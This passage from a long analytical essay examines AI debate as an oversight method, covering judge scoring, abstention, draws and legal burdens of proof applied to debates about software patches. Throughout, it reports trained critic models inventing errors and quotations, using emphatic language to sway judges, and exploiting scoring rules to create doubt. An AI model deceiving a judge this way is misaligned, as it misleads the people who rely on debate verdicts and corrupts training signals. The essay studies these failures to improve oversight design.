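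Untrained critics aren't necessarily neutral either. Arcadia Alignment told its critics not to concede, even if a solution looked right. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree or disagree, and compared debate with a format in which the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. Hearing only the proposer made judges more inclined to agree with it, whether its answer was right or wrong, while adding a critic made them less inclined to agree.

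The size of the effect depended on the models. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, where false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and false rejections stayed roughly the same. So a critic can lead a judge to accept fewer wrong answers without making it reject more right ones. However, these critics were not rewarded for winning during training, and the results don't show whether they would still have agreed with correct answers if they had been.

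### How much is tone and how much is content

The write-up of the Qwen experiment suggests that the Llama judge was swayed by emotive language. If so, a simple remedy would be to have another model rewrite each critique in neutral prose before the judge reads it. Neither experiment tried this, but the transcripts give some idea of how much it would help.

Tone clearly changed with training. Kenton and colleagues describe how the Gemini critic began using bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject solutions because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", even though the judge had been instructed to ignore persuasive language. Habits like these probably spread because they won votes, although some may just have accompanied other tactics that did.

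Removing the emotion from the Qwen critiques, though, would still leave the objection that the solution is incomplete and not a proof. This objection holds the solution to a higher standard, because a solution can reach the right answer without proving every step. A judge who adopts that standard will reject the solution even if the critic is polite.

Putting critiques in neutral prose wouldn't remove invented quotations either. It might make them more believable, since a judge may be more suspicious of a critic that uses emphatic language. Checking the content of critiques would work better. A simple program could confirm that every quotation in a critique appears in the solution.

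Two sample debates that Kenton and colleagues published show how little a critique's style can reveal about whether it is correct. In one, the critic correctly objected that the proposer had based a minimum on a value that could never occur. In the other, the critic wrongly accused the proposer of misusing the condition for a geometric sequence. Both critiques are calm and short, so a neutral rewriting would have changed almost nothing. Both also announce a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from the critic's prompt. The judge reached the right verdict in each case by working through the algebra.

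Specific claims can also persuade when they are false. In an example from Arcadia Alignment, the proposer guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. One critique said that the formula seemed to match in several small cases but insisted that it must fail elsewhere. The judge still gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. Another critique claimed that, for a network with a centre and two end points, the true average was 4 steps while the formula gave 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

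The critic was right to reject the formula but miscalculated the counterexample. A walk that starts at the centre reaches one end in its first step and then needs 4 steps on average to reach the other, so the correct figure is 5. A judge that reacts this strongly to a number it has not checked could reject a correct program because of a similar mistake.

Whether the judge checks claims may therefore matter more than how the critic phrases them. In the two pairings where debate did not help, Elasky and colleagues found that judges checked the answer far less often once a critic had spoken. The judges summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of testing it. A calm statement that the answer is wrong could sway such judges, as could a confident tone.

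An experiment could separate the effect of a critique's tone from the effect of its content. Researchers could take finished debates about correct solutions and show the same judge each one with the original critique, with a neutrally worded version that makes the same claims, and with no critique. Suppose the judge rejected 60% of the solutions with the original critique, 45% with the neutral version and 10% with none. Tone would then account for 15 of the 50 percentage points that the original critiques added to the rejection rate, and content for the other 35.

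That test would probably overstate the lasting benefit of rewriting. A critic trained with the rewriter in place would no longer gain from capital letters, and training would favour whatever survived the rewriting, such as stricter standards or plausible false details. Rewriting also discards some useful information. A critic that has confirmed a security hole should sound surer than one that only suspects it, and a rewriter that makes both sound the same hides that difference from the judge.

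A critic limited to 100 words has little room to repeat condemnations or list many suspicions, but it also has little room to explain a subtle error. In the patch debate, it might need more than 100 words to show how a malformed file gets past a length check and overwrites memory. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. If the critic seldom wins by pointing out holes that take long to explain, training will also give it less reason to look for them.

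### Whether false rejections matter if proposals improve

Kenton and colleagues defend a critic that bluffs. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer, so they care about the critic only insofar as it improves the proposer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they accept that it may lie. Elasky and colleagues take a similar view, arguing that accepting a flawed answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one only withholds reward.

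The Qwen results seem to support them, since the proposer kept improving while the judge rejected more correct solutions. This is possible partly because the training method compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose four of the eight are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones. The average score is 0.65, and correct solutions score 0.25 above that on average. Now suppose a harsher critic lowers those acceptance rates to 40% and 10%. False rejections rise from 10% to 60%, but correct solutions still score 0.15 above the group's average, so the proposer still learns to produce them, though more slowly.

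Arcadia Alignment makes the same point more generally. The proposer can improve even if the judge doesn't become more accurate, as long as the judge's verdicts still favour correct solutions on average.

The defence fails when the judge rejects nearly everything. If it accepts only 2% of correct solutions and 1% of incorrect ones, all eight attempts fail in about 89% of groups, and the proposer learns nothing from them. Something like this may have happened when the Gemini critic had no word limit and won on almost every problem. But a lack of useful reward would explain only stalled learning, not the collapse in accuracy. Perhaps the few solutions that still won did so for reasons unrelated to correctness, or perhaps the critic's training interfered with the proposer's, since one model played both roles.

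It also matters which correct solutions the judge rejects. When training compares several attempts, withholding reward from one amounts to a penalty. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 70% of sound patches that change the file-reading code, but only 20% of those that work around the fault instead. The proposer will learn to work around the fault, even when repairing the code would be better. Its patches would win more debates, and a team that looked only at wins would think it had improved.

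Researchers can detect this kind of drift on mathematics problems by checking the answers, but debate is meant for tasks where they can't check them. The paper on the Qwen experiment suggests testing the judge from time to time on questions with known answers, which would reveal an increase in false rejections. This works only if the critic behaves the same way on the test questions as on the others.

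The defence also assumes that nobody acts on the verdict. If the software team uses a debate to decide whether to install a patch, each false rejection leaves a sound patch uninstalled, however good the proposer has become. Kenton and colleagues mention that developers could sometimes run the full debate after training to catch undesirable behaviour. A critic that had learned to object to everything would then raise a false alarm about nearly every good answer.

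Rewarding the critic's bluffs is also in tension with Kenton and colleagues' own reasons for using debate. They worry that a model that earns rewards by cheating in training may become more willing to cheat in general, and they want accurate rewards mainly to prevent this. But the critic that earns rewards for invented quotations is the same model that people will later use as the proposer. If the worry is justified, it should apply to the critic's bluffs as well.

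In one somewhat reassuring experiment, Kenton and colleagues told both debaters to mislead a weakened judge. The proposer soon learned in training to ignore this instruction and solve the problems correctly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as with ordinary prompts. The critic kept making up errors. On these problems, a model could therefore make up errors as the critic and still give correct answers as the proposer. The experiment does not show whether the model would be just as honest on a task where a false answer was more likely to win.

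## Letting the judge report a probability, declare a draw or abstain

The judge that Kenton and colleagues used had to name a winner every time, however unsure it was. A designer can instead let the judge report a probability, declare a draw, or abstain from giving a verdict. These options let the judge express its doubt, but they also give a losing debater something easier to aim for than a win.

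### Judges who reported probabilities

In 2023, Michael and colleagues asked human judges to report probabilities in debates about science-fiction stories, which averaged about 27,700 characters. They used only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and every reader got right with unlimited time. As in other short-story debates, only the debaters had read the story, and they defended different answers, one of them correct. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team.

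The judge stated a probability for each answer at the start and after every round, and the debaters could see it. After each round, the judge could stop or pay a small penalty to continue. The judge's final score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer at the end, and t is the number of times the judge continued. The logarithm makes this a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Leaving the penalty aside, a judge who is 70% sure can expect about −0.88 by saying so, and about −1.10 by claiming to be 90% sure.

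Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, in which they heard from a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already given and argued poorly for wrong answers, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

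The reported probabilities were less reliable at the top of the scale. In human debates, judges who reported less than 90% confidence tended to be right more often than they claimed. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in every format. When a human debate ended with the judge at least 95% confident, the judge was right 88% of the time. The scoring rule penalizes this overconfidence. A judge who is right 88% of the time averages about −0.65 when reporting 97% confidence, against −0.53 when reporting 88%. Impatience was part of the problem. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind.

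Michael and colleagues hoped that stated probabilities would let debate "fail gracefully". If the arguments became too complex to follow, the judge would report something near 50% instead of confidently believing the wrong answer. The GPT-4 debates offer some support for this, since many reports stayed between 50% and 60% and were fairly accurate. But judges began nearly every debate close to 50% because they knew nothing about the story. A judge who starts out 90% confident in a patch would have to change their estimate more to report something near 50%.

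A report of 50% helps a user decide whether to trust an answer. In training, the same report determines the debaters' rewards.

### What a logarithmic score pays for doubt

Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Using the logarithm changes how much a debater gains by shifting the judge's probability, but it doesn't encourage honesty as it does for the judge, because a debater isn't reporting a belief. The table compares this score with a linear one, which equals the probability itself.

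| Change in the judge's credence in the debater's answer | Gain, logarithmic score (bits) | Gain, linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 3.32 | 0.09 |
| 10% to 50% | 2.32 | 0.40 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Suppose the judge is 90% confident that the patch is safe, which leaves 10% for the critic's side. The critic gains 2.32 bits by bringing the judge to 50%, but only another 0.85 by bringing the judge from there to 90% confidence that the patch is unsafe, although both shifts are 40 percentage points. The critic therefore gains nearly three times as much from creating uncertainty as from going on to convince the judge that the patch is unsafe. A critic with no case gains even more, 3.32 bits, by keeping the judge at 90% confidence that the patch is safe when the proposer could have raised it to 99%.

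The logarithmic score also makes debaters cautious. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the proposer's patch is safe, and the proposer could run a test that will move the judge to 90% if it passes and 10% if it fails. Under the logarithmic score, the proposer should run the test only if it has more than a 73% chance of passing, whereas under the linear score anything over 50% is enough. A proposer who thinks its patch is probably safe, but isn't sure, may therefore score better by not running the test and leaving the judge uncertain.

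Nor is the game zero-sum any longer. If the judge ends at 50%, the debaters score −1 each, or −2 in total. If the judge ends at 90% for one of them, their scores are −0.15 and −3.32, or about −3.47 in total. The two together do best when the judge learns nothing. This could matter when one model plays both roles, as in the Gemini experiment, because training might then favour habits that make debates inconclusive. (The Gemini rewards always added up to the same total, so they did not create this problem.)

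The human debaters in the 2023 debates do not appear to have settled for confusing the judges, who learned more per round from them than in any other format. But the debaters' scores only decided their places on a leaderboard. A model trained on the same score over thousands of debates has more opportunity to learn to raise it by confusing the judge.

The simplest fix is to score the judge and the debaters differently. The judge needs a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithm, because under a linear score a judge who is 60% sure does best by claiming to be certain. The debaters can have the linear score. It still rewards partial doubt, as when the Gemini critic's quibbles won an occasional vote, but no more than the same amount of persuasion elsewhere on the scale. A designer could go further and score debaters by the square of the probability, which gives a debater 0.24 for moving the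 judge from 10% to 50% and 0.56 for moving it from 50% to 90%. But that would encourage recklessness. The proposer with the risky test would now run it even if it had only a 31% chance of passing, and a critic at 50% would have a similar reason to gamble on a dubious accusation.

### When abstaining costs less than guessing

A judge who may abstain needs a rule for when to do so. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, traces the standard rule to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Under that rule, a machine should not name a letter if none is likely enough.

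To apply the rule to a debate, count a wrong verdict as a cost of 1, a right verdict as 0, and abstaining as c. If the judge's credence in the likelier answer is p, a verdict has an expected cost of 1 − p. The judge should abstain when that is more than c, which means when

p < 1 − c.

With two possible verdicts, a judge's credence in the more likely one is always at least 50%, so the judge never abstains if c is 0.5 or more.

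Suppose c is 0.2. The judge then accepts a patch at 80% or above, rejects it at 20% or below, and abstains in between. Suppose also that the patch is sound and the judge is at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Without the option to abstain, a critic would have to bring the judge to 50%, which takes an objection with a likelihood ratio of 9. With that option, the critic can delay the patch much more easily, because forcing an abstention only requires bringing the odds down to 4 to 1, a ratio of 2.25. Getting the patch rejected becomes much harder and takes a ratio of 36.

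Under the earlier limit on a lone critic facing a rational judge, the critic can now hold up at most 50 patches in 100, up from 20.

A low penalty for abstaining can also hold up a patch before the critic has said anything. If the penalty is 3 for accepting an unsafe patch, 1 for rejecting a safe one, and 0.2 for asking an engineer, the judge should accept only when the probability that the patch is safe is above about 93%. At 90%, accepting has an expected penalty of 0.3, so the judge should ask the engineer. This is sensible as long as the engineer can settle the matter for a penalty of 0.2.

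Chow's rule relies on accurate credences. With c at 0.1, the judges in the 2023 study who ended at least 95% confident would never have abstained. But they were right only 88% of the time, so on average they should have abstained.

### Three ways to score a draw

If the critic gets the same reward for an abstention as for a rejection, letting the judge abstain only raises the acceptance threshold. A designer can avoid this by treating an abstention as a draw and then splitting the reward between the debaters, rewarding neither of them, or dropping the debate from training.

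Splitting the reward gives each debater the same average reward as a coin flip, which already made general doubt the critic's better choice in the earlier example of a sound patch. On a hard question, the split helps an honest debater but gives a dishonest opponent the same half of the reward. A proposer whose sound argument is too long to prove gets half instead of nothing, and so does a critic who correctly senses a flaw but can't locate it.

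If neither side is rewarded for a draw, the critic in that example is better off alleging a specific flaw. But honest debaters who draw on hard questions then get no more than if they had lost. The proposer may learn to write patches that are easy to defend, even where a more complicated patch would be better. An honest critic who knows that something is wrong but can't find it has a reason to name a step at random, because even a 5% chance of being right is better than none. The rule could therefore lead critics to replace vague doubts with false specific ones, which judges sometimes find more convincing.

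Dropping an unresolved debate helps a debater who would otherwise have lost, even though training then neither encourages nor discourages what the debaters wrote. In the same example, general doubt won 5% of debates and left 40% unresolved. If the designer drops the unresolved debates, the critic has won 5 of every remaining 60, or about 8%, which is slightly worse than the 10% it gets from a specific allegation. If general doubt left more than half of the debates unresolved, it would become the better choice for the critic. Dropping these debates spares an honest debater from losing them, but it also means that a model gets no practice on the questions that are hardest to judge.

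Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, used this rule to compare models rather than train them. Eight models set each other mathematics questions and attacked each other's answers, and an answer stood unless a critic proved a specific error in it. If nobody could settle whether an alleged error was real, the episode did not count towards the ranking. Marro and colleagues analysed the dropped episodes separately, which is a useful precaution because dropping episodes can inflate a model's record. If a model wins 60 of 100 episodes, then learns to leave 20 of its 40 losses unresolved, its win rate rises from 60% to 75% (60 of 80), although its answers are no better.

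The effect of a draw option also depends on who can declare the draw. If the judge alone decides, a losing debater can force a draw by confusing the judge. If both debaters have to agree, the one who is ahead can refuse. Requiring agreement would work well when two honest debaters both see that a question is undecidable, but a confused judge would still not know what to do when one debater insists on a verdict.

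There is little direct evidence about draws in training. Kenton and colleagues report their unsuccessful preliminary runs with draws in a single sentence, which also covers fixed critics. The sentence gives neither the payoff for a draw nor the number of draws. The result is a reason not to expect an easy gain from draws, but it can't show how best to score them.

### Model judges that could abstain

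A judge that is allowed to abstain may still pick a side. Xu tested this on factual claims accompanied by written evidence. A judge could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was not enough to decide. On 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labelled as conflicting, four models available in 2026 chose "supports" or "refutes" between 21% and 48% of the time, even though their instructions prohibited this and included three worked examples. When the instructions only named the four verdicts, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%. The judges also picked a side on some claims that lacked enough evidence.

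The judges often seem to have noticed the conflict. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models said yes for about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. A confidence threshold misses many of these errors. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear certain masks for a long time. An earlier panel of three models refuted the claim with an average confidence of 96%, so Chow's rule would have let the verdict through. (Nobody independently checked the dataset's labels, and the judges read curated evidence and not a debate, so the rates may not carry over.)

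Models may avoid abstaining because they learn from scores that treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Xu mentions this explanation but does not test it. Whatever the reason, a judge that avoids abstaining will settle many unresolved debates by habit, just as it would without the option to abstain.

Model judges may abstain mostly on one kind of question. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), most abstentions by the language models came from a single set of conversations, and nearly all of those concerned whether a system had recovered from its errors. The models mostly abstained on the same items as another judge, which suggests that the questions were hard to assess rather than that individual judges abstained too readily. Another judge in the study answered seven of these questions and got all seven wrong, so abstaining looks sensible here. But a critic could exploit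 such a pattern if it learned to steer debates towards such questions.

Software can also turn a failure to decide into a verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes two model judges debating which of two answers was better. If the program could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and if it could not read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. It did not record how often this happened. A judge whose first reply was "I can't tell" in an unexpected format could therefore have been counted as voting for A. Xu instead counted two unusable replies as declining to take a side.

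Other designs leave no way to abstain. Elasky and colleagues had judges mark each debater as correct or incorrect, with a confidence between 50% and 100%. A judge could mark both debaters correct or both incorrect, but even at 50% confidence it had to choose a label for each. If training uses only the labels, a judge that is guessing gives the same reward as one that is certain.

### What happens after the judge abstains

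If the judge abstains, the software team still has no decision on the patch. The team may ask someone else, gather more evidence or do nothing, and each of these favours one side in the meantime. For example, doing nothing keeps a new patch out, which favours its critic, but leaves an installed patch in place, which favours its defender.

Referring unresolved debates to a more reliable reviewer can remove most of the reward for creating doubt, if the reviewer's verdict determines the debaters' rewards. Suppose an engineer reviews every unresolved debate and wrongly rejects 5% of sound patches. An unresolved debate about a sound patch is then worth 0.05 to the critic. In the earlier example, the critic preferred creating doubt only when an unresolved debate was worth more than 0.125, so it would now do better to allege a specific flaw.

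But if unreviewed patches count as rejections, the engineer must review more than 92% of unresolved debates to bring the critic's payoff below 0.125. The team can reduce this work by having the engineer review a random tenth of the unresolved debates, counting each of those ten times in training, and ignoring the rest. The critic's average payoff is then still 0.05, though the reward is noisier.

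Escalating a patch can also amount to rejecting it if the review is delayed long enough. Suppose the team writes 100 patches a week, the critic forces abstention on 50 of them, and engineers have time to review 20. The queue then grows by 30 patches a week, most of them sound. The team should respond by raising the penalty for abstention, c. If c goes from 0.2 to 0.4, the judge accepts any patch it considers at least 60% likely to be sound, the critic needs a likelihood ratio of 6 to force abstention, and the most it can send for review falls to 25 patches in 100.

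Reviewing takes less work when the reviewer only has to settle the point in dispute. Marro and colleagues sent an alleged error to human experts only when a panel of models disagreed about it, and the experts ruled on that error, not the whole answer. This took about 90 hours of work for 2,464 answers. When much weaker models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the experts, the rankings hardly changed. This approach requires a critic to name a specific error, because an engineer who hears only that a patch might have a flaw somewhere has to review the whole patch.

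Xu points out that searching for more evidence can settle a claim when evidence is missing, but not when the judge already has all of it and it points both ways. For the patch, running a test is likely to be more useful than another round of argument, because a critic can fill that round with new suspicions. Judges in the 2023 study lost 0.05 from their score for each extra round. A judge at 50% should therefore continue only if the next round is likely to move them to about 63% or more in one direction or the other. A critic who can keep the exchange less informative than that gives the judge a reason to stop while still unsure.

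The team could also accept the patch and keep a record of the doubt. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, built a system like this for questions such as whether free will exists. A model scores each challenge and the reply to it, and if the scores are too close, the exchange is unresolved. In effect, the defender wins an unresolved exchange but must add the uncertainty to its written position. The position misses the boost that a successful reply would bring, but its overall strength rating does not fall, as it would if the defender lost the exchange.

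A reviewer may also be unable to decide. In the mathematics comparison, an episode that the human experts could not resolve dropped out of the ranking. The software team can't leave a patch undecided in this way, because the code is either running or not. It has to decide beforehand whether to run the code if a disagreement is never resolved.

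## Deciding which side must prove its case

Like an AI debate with a default verdict, a court must reach a decision even when witnesses have forgotten what happened and documents are missing. The law therefore sets in advance which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It treats producing evidence and convincing the judge with it as separate duties, while a default verdict in an AI debate usually combines them.

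### Bringing evidence and convincing the judge

According to *Economics of Evidence and Proof*, the burden of production determines which party must produce evidence on a disputed fact. A party who brings too little loses by default, before the other side has to answer. The burden of persuasion is how certain the judge or jury must be. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) also mentions a tie-breaking rule for civil cases in which each side seems exactly 50% likely to be right.

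In most American civil cases, the claimant must show that their account is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence (in Britain, the balance of probabilities). Some serious civil matters require "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts do not attach a fixed number to reasonable doubt. Kaplow observes that prosecutors might often be able to meet a 95% standard, but that 99.99% would be prohibitive in most cases.

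A software team could apply both burdens in a debate about its patch. Suppose the burden of production requires the proposer to submit test results from 200 malformed files. If it submits none, it loses without the critic having to argue. Clean results meet that burden, but the proposer must also meet the burden of persuasion. If the standard is 95% confidence and the judge ends up 90% confident in the patch, the proposer still loses.

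A burden can also shift during a case. Courts commonly presume that a properly addressed and posted letter arrived. Once the sender shows that they posted it, the addressee has to offer evidence that it never came. In American civil courts, a presumption usually shifts only this burden of production, so if the addressee offers evidence, the sender still has to persuade the court. In an AI debate, if clean test results shifted only the burden of production, the critic of the patch might answer them with one odd warning message, and the proposer would again have to bring the judge to 95%. If the results shifted the burden of persuasion too, the critic would have to convince the judge that the patch was unsafe.

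### What a burden saves and what it changes

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of proof as a way to keep litigation cheap, because placing it on the right party reduces how much information anyone has to send to the court.

Suppose 90 of 100 patches are safe, both debaters know which, and whoever is right can prove it. Proving that a patch is safe takes 10 hours, and demonstrating a hole in an unsafe one takes 2. If the proposer has the burden of proof, it proves the 90 safe patches in 900 hours and loses on the other 10. If the critic has the burden, it demonstrates holes in the 10 unsafe patches in 20 hours, and the judge accepts the other 90. The verdicts are the same because the judge can infer the truth whenever the side with the burden offers no proof.

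Now suppose the critic can find only 6 of the 10 holes. Putting the burden on the critic takes 12 hours but lets 4 holes through. This saves the team 888 hours, or 222 for each hole let through. If a hole in live code does the team more harm than losing 222 hours, the proposer should bear the burden.

Burdens of proof also affect what people do before any case begins, which is Kaplow's main subject. Making liability easier to prove deters some harmful acts, but it also discourages some harmless ones, such as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of lawsuits. The best standard depends on how many acts of each kind a change would prevent, and on how much harm or benefit those acts would bring. These quantities have little to do with whether a particular defendant is more likely than not to be liable, so the best standard may be far above or below 50%.

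Training affects a proposer in much the same way. If critics can win rejections easily, the proposer has more reason to avoid both unsafe patches and sound patches that are hard to defend. This can make a count of false rejections misleading. Suppose 100 faults each have a sound but complicated repair. If the judge rejects half of such repairs, the proposer may learn to attempt only 10, of which the judge rejects 5. If the team demands stronger evidence from the critic, so that the judge rejects only a fifth, the proposer may attempt 60, of which the judge rejects 12. False rejections have more than doubled, but the team gets 48 good repairs instead of 5. Kaplow describes the same effect in law, where a stricter standard of proof can increase the number of mistaken findings of liability because more people go ahead with harmless acts that might land them in court.

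He also warns against judging a system by its ratio of correct to mistaken findings. If the law deterred everyone from harmful acts, the only findings of liability would be mistakes. Likewise, if training made every patch sound, every rejection would be a mistake, however rare rejections were. The team should instead track the share of sound patches that the judge rejects and check which kinds of patch the proposer has stopped writing.

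Sanchirico (2008) concludes in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden of proof on the other party gives the dispute its greatest influence on that conduct. A patch debate concerns the proposer's work, so the critic would bear the burden, which would favour the proposer. This seems right for a patch whose safety takes too long to prove. A proposer who had to prove it would lose whether or not the patch was sound, and would gain nothing by making it sound. But when the critic can't find flaws, putting the burden on the critic also gives the proposer no reason to make the patch sound, because the proposer wins either way.

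Stating the burden of proof in writing may help. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) examines courts in which the parties may distort the evidence. The balance of probabilities, combined with rules that exclude some evidence, can give people the right incentives to take care, but it can also lead to inefficient outcomes. Telling courts which side bears the burden helps coordinate everyone on a better outcome. An AI judge's unwritten habit of favoring one side gives debaters no such guidance, because they can discover it only by winning and losing debates.

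### Positive proof or failure to refute

Michael and colleagues contrast two ways to decide a debate. Their last resort is to decide only when one side has proved its case. This rules out questions whose true answers have no proof short enough for the judge, including many that researchers wanted to use debate to answer. The alternative, in the spirit of the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, is to treat a debater's failure to refute an argument as proof of it. Debate can then still be used for the hard questions, but this method goes wrong if the debater failed for some reason other than the argument being true.

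People often fail to refute false arguments. Judges in the 2023 study got about two dozen human debates wrong. In 46% of these, the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed, and in 21% they did not respond to the opponent. These were mostly experienced debaters with the story in front of them. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could rely more on failure to refute as debaters improve and judges learn what debaters can do. That may work for missed evidence, but it won't work for an obfuscated argument whose flaw no debater could find, unless the judge knows the flaw would be that hard to find.

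Some evidence suggests that having an opponent lets debaters prove less. The single advisers in the study quoted about 402 characters of the story per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together, yet judges did worse with the advisers. Michael and colleagues think that advisers needed more quotations because nobody could contradict them, while a debater's claim became more credible if the opponent could not refute it. If so, debate reduced the need to present evidence, as Hay and Spier say a well-placed burden of proof does.

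A critic's silence is informative only if the critic would have gained by speaking. If the judge rejects unresolved claims by default, the critic can win by merely hinting at a flaw. But a critic who has found a flaw must describe it or lose when the judge accepts whatever hasn't been refuted. Treating failure to refute as proof therefore makes that failure better evidence that the claim is true.

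The judge could also assign burdens during the debate. Judges in the 2023 study wrote comments to the debaters between rounds, and could use them to place burdens on either side. In the patch debate, the judge could require the critic to hand over its complete test log, which the proposer cannot obtain. However, a critic with no evidence might spend its turns arguing that the proposer should have to prove more.

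Kaplow notes that demanding strong evidence from the prosecution in criminal trials makes it harder for police and prosecutors to abuse their power. The same reasoning supports demanding evidence from an AI critic rewarded for every rejection, which resembles a prosecutor who earns a bonus for every conviction. American prosecutors also tend to have more money than the defence and better access to forensic laboratories. In AI debate, Michael and colleagues point out, using the same model on both sides could remove differences in skill and information. Their tasks would still be unequal, because a critic can suggest in one sentence that a flaw exists, while a proposer may need thousands of steps to show that there is none.

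### Four rules against two dishonest strategies

In a hypothetical set of 100 long arguments, each for the safety of a different patch, 80 are true and 20 contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. The proposer does not have time to prove any of them, and the critic claims that each contains a mistake somewhere. The table compares how four rules handle a critic who doubts a true argument and a proposer who hides a flaw in a false one.

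| Rule | Doubting a true long argument | Hiding a flaw in a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Reject unless proved | Succeeds: the judge rejects all 80 | Fails: the judge rejects all 20 |
| Accept unless refuted | Fails: the judge accepts all 80 | Succeeds: the judge accepts all 20 |
| Shift the burden to the critic after an adequate first case | Succeeds if the true argument falls short of the first test | Succeeds if the false argument passes the first test |
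| Require the critic to name a checkable flaw | Fails, unless the judge upholds a flaw that isn't real | Succeeds, unless the critic guesses the flaw or the judge upholds a wrong one |

Reversing the default turns 80 false rejections into 20 false acceptances. The dishonest critic's strategy then never works and the dishonest proposer's always does, but the judge is no better at telling true arguments from false ones. Tossing a coin for each argument would let each strategy succeed half the time, producing 40 false rejections and 10 false acceptances. Kaplow makes the general point that, roughly speaking, a system's accuracy determines its overall error rate, and the burden of proof determines how the errors divide between the two kinds.

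Shifting the burden to the critic after the proposer makes an adequate first case can do better, but only if the first test separates true arguments from false ones. Suppose the proposer must explain every length check and answer questions about ten steps the judge chooses. If the proposer passes, the critic must persuade the judge that the patch is unsafe. If 90% of true arguments and 60% of false ones pass the test, the judge wrongly rejects 8 and wrongly accepts 12. If 90% of both pass, the judge wrongly rejects 8 and wrongly accepts 18, the same result as rejecting a random tenth of all the arguments.

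Training can also weaken the test, because a proposer rewarded for passing will learn which explanations satisfy the judge, including explanations of false arguments. The 60% is therefore likely to rise. The sensitivity condition in the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues could serve as a stricter first test, because good explanations would not help a fragile argument pass. But fragile true arguments would fail too, and the critic would win without saying anything.

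Requiring a checkable flaw works best when the critic can find one. A critic who knows how a malformed file gets past the length check has to produce that file and can no longer win by hinting that one exists. When nobody can find the flaw, an honest critic can only guess, and the rule amounts to accepting the claim unless it is refuted.

The rule also gives a dishonest critic a reason to invent specific flaws. Suppose the judge wrongly upholds 10% of invented flaws. If the critic names one in each of the 100 arguments, the judge wrongly rejects 8 true arguments and still accepts 18 false ones. If the critic names ten in each, and the judge's mistakes are independent, the judge upholds at least one in 65% of the arguments. The judge then rejects 52 of the 80 true arguments and accepts only 7 of the 20 false ones. The more flaws the critic invents, the further the outcome moves back towards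 rejecting every argument.

Letting the critic name only one flaw would prevent this, and would barely hinder an honest critic, because one real flaw is enough to win. How well the rule works then depends on how the judge checks the flaw. If the judge can run the critic's file and see whether the program overwrites its memory, the judge will almost never uphold an invented flaw. The judge will uphold many more if all they can do is read two conflicting accounts of a legal or historical argument.

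*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) proposes replacing the law's 50% threshold with a ratio of probabilities, which could similarly weaken vague doubts. The change is partly meant to address a puzzle about claims with several elements. If a claimant must prove two independent points and each is 70% likely, each passes the 50% threshold, but the chance that both are true is only 49%. A ratio can compare the claimant's whole account, at 49%, with one rival account at a time. The most likely rivals, in which one particular point is false and the other is true, are each 21% likely, so the claimant wins.

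Such a comparison would strongly favour the proposer in the earlier patch argument, which has 30 independent steps, each 96% likely to hold. The chance that all 30 hold is about 29%, while the chance that only one particular step fails is about 1.2%. The proposer's account is therefore 24 times as likely as any rival account that names a single faulty step, and the critic can't win by saying that some step is probably wrong. But there is about a 71% chance that at least one step is wrong, and the judge has accepted the argument anyway. The comparison protects true arguments from vague doubt at the expense of making flaws in false ones easier to hide.

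### A citation rule and a sceptic's veto

Kenton and colleagues told their judge to reject any solution that cites an advanced result without proof, which places a burden of production on the proposer. Standard facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree need no proof, and the judge decides what counts as advanced. The rule is sensible because nobody in the debate can look anything up, and the prompt warns that the proposer may cite results that do not exist. The proposer chooses which results its solution relies on, so it's reasonable to make it supply the proofs.

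The rule can also make a correct answer lose, even though the same prompt tells the judge to decide by whether the final answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues score the judge against a reference answer, so a judge who followed the citation rule and rejected a correct answer would be marked wrong. The rule also lets the critic win without finding an error. If the critic convinces the judge that a theorem is advanced, the proposer loses even if the theorem is true and properly used. A list of permitted theorems would leave less room for this argument than the judge's discretion does.

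Parties in court normally know what they have to prove. The standard prompts for the proposer and critic did not include the citation rule, although the prompt for a proposer meant to mislead the judge included a version of it. A proposer with the standard prompt therefore had to learn the rule from the debates it lost.

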